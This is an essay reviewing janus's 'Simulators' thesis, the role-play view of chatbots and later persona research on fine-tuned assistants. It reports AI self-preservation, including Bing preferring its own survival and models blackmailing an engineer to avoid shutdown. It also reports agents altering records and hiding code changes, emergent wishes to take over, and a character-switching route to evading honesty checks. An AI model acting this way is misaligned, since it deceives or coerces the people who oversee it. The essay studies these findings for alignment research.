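Over a document with tokens w₁ to w_T, the penalties add up to

L = − Σₜ ln P(wₜ₊₁ | w₁ … wₜ)

If the next word in a document is "coffee" and the model gave "tea" 90% of the probability, training penalizes the model, but the next context still contains "coffee". Reinforcement learning on whole texts instead adjusts the model to raise the average of some reward R(w₁ … w_T) over texts the model has generated. An early token can then increase the reward by leading to an easier situation later.

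In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network generates pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones, so the generator has some control over what it is judged on. janus describes a GAN for anime characters that always drew them in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and the generator did better by avoiding them. GPT can't avoid the hard parts of its training text in this way.

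janus points out several gaps in the argument. In a transformer, the type of network GPT uses, the calculations at one position in the text are available at later positions. Training can therefore favour calculations that help with future tokens, even if they make the prediction of the current token somewhat worse. When Adam Jermyn asked about this, janus explained that the model still has no influence over what the future tokens are. Jermyn's summary was that a model might generalise in a way that produces self-fulfilling prophecies, but that training doesn't specifically select for this.

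In a footnote, janus adds that accurate prediction might reward planning inside the network, with the prediction as the goal. A simulated character could also seek power even if the simulator did not. A character with access to a bank account would be dangerous for the same reasons as any other agent with the same abilities.

Both arguments also depend on inner alignment, which here means that the trained network really does aim at prediction and will continue to in new situations. Low training error doesn't guarantee this, because a network with some other aim could score just as well if predicting well served that aim for the time being. janus states this condition in the essay's opening summary and, near the end, lists how to test for it as an open question. The case is fairly strong as an argument about the incentives in base training, but showing that a particular network is safe would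 also require establishing inner alignment, the most important premise.

### The hash and the writer

In April 2023, Yudkowsky published *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, which ends by denying that GPTs are simulators. He mainly argues that predicting a person can be harder than being that person. Someone can make up a nonsense word without effort, but a mind would need to know a great deal about that person to give the right word a 20% chance in advance. Text on the internet also includes experimental results and news that no human could have foreseen. So the prediction task keeps rewarding improvement past the human level.

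One of Yudkowsky's examples is a hash followed by its input. A hash function f turns a piece of text into a short code, and is designed to be easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. A person who posts such a pair starts with the input s, computes h = f(s), and pastes h first. A reader who has seen only h has to find s. For an ideal predictor,

P(s | h) = P(s) / Σ P(s′), if f(s) = h, and 0 otherwise

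where the sum runs over all the inputs s′ that have the code h. As an invented example, if the input is one of a million common passwords, the writer computed one hash and the predictor may have to try a million.

The LessWrong user habryka relied on this post in a review of "Simulators" that calls the essay's core thesis wrong. habryka takes a simulator to be something that predicts a system by working out how it changes from one moment to the next and applying that rule repeatedly. This method can't solve the hash problem, because the writer had the input before the hash, and a step-by-step simulation of the writer would need the input too. habryka also expects GPT-4 to answer many arithmetic and geography questions by ordinary problem-solving, without simulating a person.

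The example is good evidence that the training task is different from simulating a writer, but weaker evidence about how GPT works, because GPT can't do the task either. Yudkowsky says the same of a similar example with large prime numbers. A commenter on his post complained that the title makes a claim about what GPTs are, while the argument supports only a claim about what they are trained to do. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, makes a related point about confusing levels, and argues that at the levels where an AI is a next-token predictor, humans are predictors of their next sensation.

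The review is more convincing about the conclusions people drew from "Simulators". Some readers had told habryka that language models could never outperform humans because they only simulate human thinking, or that making them bigger was safe because it would only make the simulation more faithful. Neither claim follows from the essay. janus says that a predictor's abilities may exceed those of the people in its data, and the prediction orthogonality thesis allows dangerous simulacra.

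### What counts as the simulation

Zack M. Davis replied that habryka had missed the point. Davis agreed that language models are predictors and probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward, and thought janus could perhaps have chosen a better word. But Davis thought the important point was that developers had found a way to copy intelligence from data, and that the result wasn't any of the things in Bostrom's chapter.

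Charlie Steiner replied more specifically that the text is the state of the simulated world, and GPT supplies the rule for getting from one state to the next. This differs from the mistaken reading that GPT keeps a model of the physical Earth inside the network and runs it forward to predict what somebody will type. On Steiner's reading, the hash example is a weak objection, because how GPT computes each step is a separate matter. But a perfect simulator of text would still have to produce the right input after each hash, so the example shows how far GPT is from perfect.

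habryka then asked what this weaker claim rules out. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, also looks ahead from one position to the next, so it could count as a simulator as well. The answer was that AlphaZero, shown the opening of one of Magnus Carlsen's games, wouldn't go on to play in Carlsen's style. Like other chess engines, it looks for the best move and not for the one a particular player would make.

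Another commenter suggested predicting a base model's output by working out which real process most probably produced the text so far, and what that process would write next. habryka agreed that this gives reasonable predictions, but said it mostly restates the training task. That seems right, and Steiner had already conceded that the simulator view is no more accurate than thinking directly about next-token prediction. Its advantage is that it's quicker to think with. Turner, another critic, doubted even that, because "it was simulating someone who would say that" can explain any output after the fact.

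The essay's wording mostly supports Steiner. janus writes about "behavioral" simulations and says copying a brain isn't necessary for a convincing virtual person. But janus also writes that GPT clones the behaviour of a universe, and a reader could easily take that as a claim about what happens inside the network.

In a review of the essay, janus described it as saying mostly "obvious and uncontroversial things" and providing words for them. Janus thought people who found it controversial had mostly misread it, although some had correctly guessed at other things janus believes. In a separate comment, janus responded to the distinction in Yudkowsky's title by writing, "Predictors are (with a sampling loop) simulators!"

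This is a good defence of the vocabulary, but it doesn't help the alignment arguments much. If "simulator" only describes how the text evolves, readers can't infer from the term whether the network will keep behaving that way in situations unlike its training. One of the commenters who defended janus against habryka had the same worry and preferred to say that GPT "currently produces simulations".

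## Role-play, fine-tuning and what the view implies for alignment

The role-play paper is McDonell's most direct published statement on safety. Shanahan and colleagues wanted to use everyday words such as "believes" and "wants" for chatbots without treating the chatbots as people. They compare a chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre, who starts from a short description and works out the rest of the part on stage. Everything the user types can change the part. If a conversation starts to resemble a love triangle, the chatbot becomes likely to play a rejected lover, even though its designers asked for a polite assistant.

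### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of 20 questions to show that a chatbot's character isn't settled from the start, unlike a character in a scripted play. In the game, a human player picks an object before the other player tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. When a chatbot takes the first player's role, the text doesn't contain an object, so the model only has to give answers that are consistent with one another. Each answer rules out some objects and leaves the rest possible.

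Suppose the guesser gives up, asks what the object was, and then has the program generate that reply a second time. If three objects still fit, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (invented numbers), the chance that both replies name the same object is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

So the two replies differ 62% of the time, although each fits all the earlier answers. A player who had chosen an object would name the same one again. The paper describes this behaviour but doesn't report how often it happens.

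Two different objects are good evidence that the model hadn't settled on one, but the same object twice is weaker evidence that it had, since the model may strongly favour that object. A chatbot can also commit to an object by recording it in a hidden note, as Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote, and many current assistants write hidden reasoning before they reply. The game therefore supports the fairly modest claim that a model needn't have decided anything the context leaves open. Shanahan and colleagues think this also applies to the character a chatbot plays, but they take no position on whether the network represents the possible characters internally.

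### Errors, inventions and lies

A person may say something false because they believe it, because they want to deceive someone, or because they tend to make things up. Shanahan and colleagues think only the last literally applies to a chatbot, which in their view has no beliefs or intentions. But a chatbot can play a character who has them, so its false statements can resemble any of the three cases. Sampling the reply many times helps to tell them apart.

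If the model is making something up, its answers will vary a lot in meaning from one sample to the next, but they will agree if the character is sincere and the weights contain outdated information. In the paper's example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup keeps naming France, the 2018 winner, as champion.

A deceptive character may also give the same answer each time, so the test for deception is to change the context. In the paper's example, someone has prompted a base model to sell cars for more than they are worth. Buyer A knows a car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer is likely to lie to A about the age and to B about the mileage. An investigator who plays both buyers in separate conversations will get contradictory answers.

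These tests suit base models better than current assistants. Fine-tuning makes a model's answers less varied, so an invented answer could be the same every time and look like a sincere mistake. The test for deception also misses a lie that works on everybody, because the dealer would have no reason to change it.

### Characters that want to survive

Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that, if it had to choose between the user's survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own". Shanahan and colleagues attribute this to the training text, in which nearly everyone who says "I" is a human with a body and a fear of death. A model that continues human-like dialogue will tend to express similar attitudes. Science fiction adds a more specific character to copy, the AI that attacks people to protect itself.

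It isn't clear what such a character would try to save. The paper suggests it could be the hardware, the process serving all current users, the single instance in this conversation, or a stored copy that someone could restart later. A chatbot may begin with several of these possibilities open and narrow them down as it talks, as in the game of 20 questions.

Shanahan and colleagues' first safety claim is that no hidden agenda lies behind the characters. They argue that when a user gets a chatbot to make threats, this doesn't reveal the real model, because the model has no true voice and it is "role-play all the way down". This is much the same position as janus's "roleplay sans player". Shanahan and colleagues support it by describing how base models work, but report no experiment that could have found an agenda.

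The second claim is that this should reassure people only a little. If a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, a user who loses money to it is harmed just as much if it was only playing a character. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) later went further, writing that little separates role-play from the real thing when an agent makes plans and carries them out with tools. The agent's emails and purchases are real either way. Shanahan still denied that such agents have needs or desires of their own.

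In the role-play paper, Shanahan and colleagues say that the effect of fine-tuning on their view is unclear, and that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down. They also cite experiments by Perez and colleagues in which some training from human feedback made models express a desire for self-preservation more often. They recommend using the language of role-play even for these models, because taking the desire literally would be just as problematic. But doubts about the literal reading don't show that the role-play reading is right.

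### What would follow for alignment

If the simulator has no goals, a chatbot's safety depends mostly on which character the simulator produces and how stable that character is. janus's prediction orthogonality thesis implies that one well-behaved character is little guarantee that the next will be well-behaved too.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a network's internal activity that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual assistant character. Models drifted from that character in conversations about their own workings or with emotionally vulnerable users, and some then behaved in harmful or bizarre ways. Keeping the activity within a fixed range along this direction made their behaviour more stable, even when users tried to talk them into another persona. The paper concludes that later training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character.

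The view also makes text about AI important. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) pointed out that developers asked models to play a helpful AI assistant but barely specified its character, so the models had to fill in the rest, partly from what people wrote about language models. Many characters, including deceptive ones, could behave well throughout training. One commenter took nostalgebraist to mean that text about misaligned AI affects which of these characters a model ends up with.

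In the comments under *the void*, nostalgebraist suggested that people describe the AI they want in as much detail as they describe disasters, and that developers be honest with the character about what it is. A commenter added that some people in janus's circle were already trying to get favourable material about AI into training data. In another comment, evhub, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with nearly all of the essay but doubted that discussing future alignment problems has a substantial effect.

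A model without goals of its own could also help alignment researchers. In early 2023, janus and Nicholas Kees Dupuis proposed cyborgism, in which a researcher steers a base model through a tool such as Loom. They preferred this to handing research over to an autonomous AI, because people would have to trust that AI's goals before they had solved the alignment problem. The proposal relies on the researcher to notice when a simulated expert is wrong, which is hard in a field with few settled answers.

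### Fine-tuning as evidence about a character

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the view to fine-tuned assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They do not claim the idea is original, and they cite janus and the role-play paper among their predecessors.

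Marks and colleagues' main evidence is a surprising result called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer simple coding requests with insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code. An ideal reasoner would weigh the possible characters in the same way that it would weigh the possible writers of a prompt.

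In an invented example, the Assistant has a 98% probability of being helpful and a 2% probability of being malicious. A helpful character gives insecure code in 1% of answers and a malicious one in 50%. A single insecure answer raises the probability of malice to about 51%, because 0.02 × 0.5 is slightly more than 0.98 × 0.01. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would probably have supplied it, and the probability of malice would have stayed near 2%. Consistent with this, when researchers added such a request to the training prompts, the same code no longer made the model broadly misaligned.

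Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o after training of this kind, which they called a "toxic persona". Turning it up or down made the misbehaviour stronger or weaker. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. This suggests that fine-tuning reused something the base model had learned from stories and other writing, as the persona account predicts. The finding also fits a rival account in which the training gave the model a general inclination to do harm, since a network could well use the same internal pattern to describe bad behaviour and to produce it.

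A less alarming case is harder to explain on that rival view. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it stated that the United States has 38 states. No goal connects these behaviours, but both are what we would expect from a nineteenth-century writer. The case doesn't favour "simulator" over "predictor", though, because a predictor that infers a document's date would make the same mistake.

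### Where the strict version fails

In its strictest form, the simulator view treats a fine-tuned assistant as a base model with different expectations about one character. Marks and colleagues report a test that counts against this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says a coin flip will decide the model's task. If the coin lands heads, the task is to work out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and if it lands tails, to plan how to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result of the flip, and the model fills in the next word.

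The word "heads" or "tails" belongs to the user, so the Assistant's preferences shouldn't affect it. But the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held across 50 prompts, made from five tasks the model likes and five it dislikes, with heads and tails swapped in half of them. The base model usually gave heads and tails about half the probability each.

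The result fits the idea that the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues offer two other explanations: the Assistant's traits carry over into every character the model writes, or the model has learned to expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Each of these explanations conflicts at least partly with the idea that the simulator is neutral.

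Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared how well seven base models and their fine-tuned versions predict what a person would say next in a conversation. The base models predicted human text about as well as their own output, while the fine-tuned versions predicted their own output very well and human text much less well. This supports the 2021 picture of a base model as a mixture of possible writers and suggests that fine-tuning narrows the mixture towards a single voice.

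A fine-tuned model keeps some of its own habits when it plays somebody else. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models play the characters from there. When interviewed within the stories, the models remembered who they were playing. The researchers also checked what each model would do without the persona at 3,846 decision points. The persona changed how forcefully the character acted in fewer than one case in five. In about one case in six, the model would by default hold back where the persona called for pressing on. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, and the most common ending was a standstill.

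The Astral Codex Ten essay *Janus Simulators* suggested that a fine-tuned GPT still only simulates, but always simulates the same helpful assistant. The ANIMASK result is consistent with that if the assistant is partly playing the other roles. It is equally consistent with the model itself being an agent that plays the roles, an idea janus rejected for base models. In either case, users need to know something about the model as well as the fictional character to predict what the character will do.

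### Stories about well-behaved AIs

If AI characters come partly from stories, training a model on better stories should improve its characters. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after earlier Claude models had misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They think the main cause was that the safety training consisted mostly of chat and hardly covered situations where the model uses tools. In those situations, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories do. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

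They then trained a base model on made-up documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why) and on stories about AIs that behave well, followed by ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. The stories weren't about blackmail and contained no examples of the test. In related experiments, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

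Kutasov and colleagues also tried training directly on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a similar temptation, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well as the largest set of temptation examples. But when they left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

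The story experiment is probably the best evidence that the view is useful for alignment, since it started from an idea about characters and changed how the model acted. It also weakens evhub's doubt, as does a study by Tice and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues. In that study, adding more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the training text made the finished assistant worse. Both studies added text deliberately, though, so ordinary discussion on the internet could still have only a small effect. The advice experiment is less specific evidence for the view, because a model that learned ethical principles without any notion of a character could improve in the same way.

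Anthropic later looked for failures in other simulated jobs and found agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a problem for the persona account, because if training revealed one coherent Assistant to the model, evidence of good character in one setting should carry over to others, as evidence of bad character did with the insecure code. A defender can say that different settings call up different characters, but that explains a failure afterwards without predicting where it will happen, which was Turner's complaint about "Simulators".

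### Goals from reward training

Critics think the character view will fail as developers use more reinforcement learning. *how does reinforcement learning affect models*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that rewards push a model towards whatever strategy earns them, whether or not any human-like character would use it. Its main evidence is that strong reward training can make a model's written reasoning harder to read and less faithful to how the model reached its answer. If training only selected among existing characters, that reasoning should have stayed recognisably human.

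Marks and colleagues accept that a goal-directed system doesn't need a persona, since networks that start from random weights have learned to play Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone, with no human characters to draw on. But they expect language models to reuse characters they have already learned, because doing so is an easy way to fit later training. They found no sign in 2025 that the account was predicting behaviour less well. This was their impression rather than a measurement, and they think much more reward training could change it.

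They also describe how a model could deceive people without any of its characters lying. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob really doesn't know the answer, so someone checking each character for honesty would find nothing wrong.

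The philosopher Costa (2026) raises a different objection in *The Ghost in the Grammar*, arguing that words such as "persona" and "intention" shape how researchers build their tests as well as how they interpret the results. Costa's main example is Anthropic's original study of the blackmail scenarios. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds had proposed role-play as a way to guard against anthropomorphism, whereas Marks and colleagues recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about the Assistant, though not about the network. Their advice is safe only if the Assistant accounts for nearly everything the system does, and they say they are unsure whether it does.
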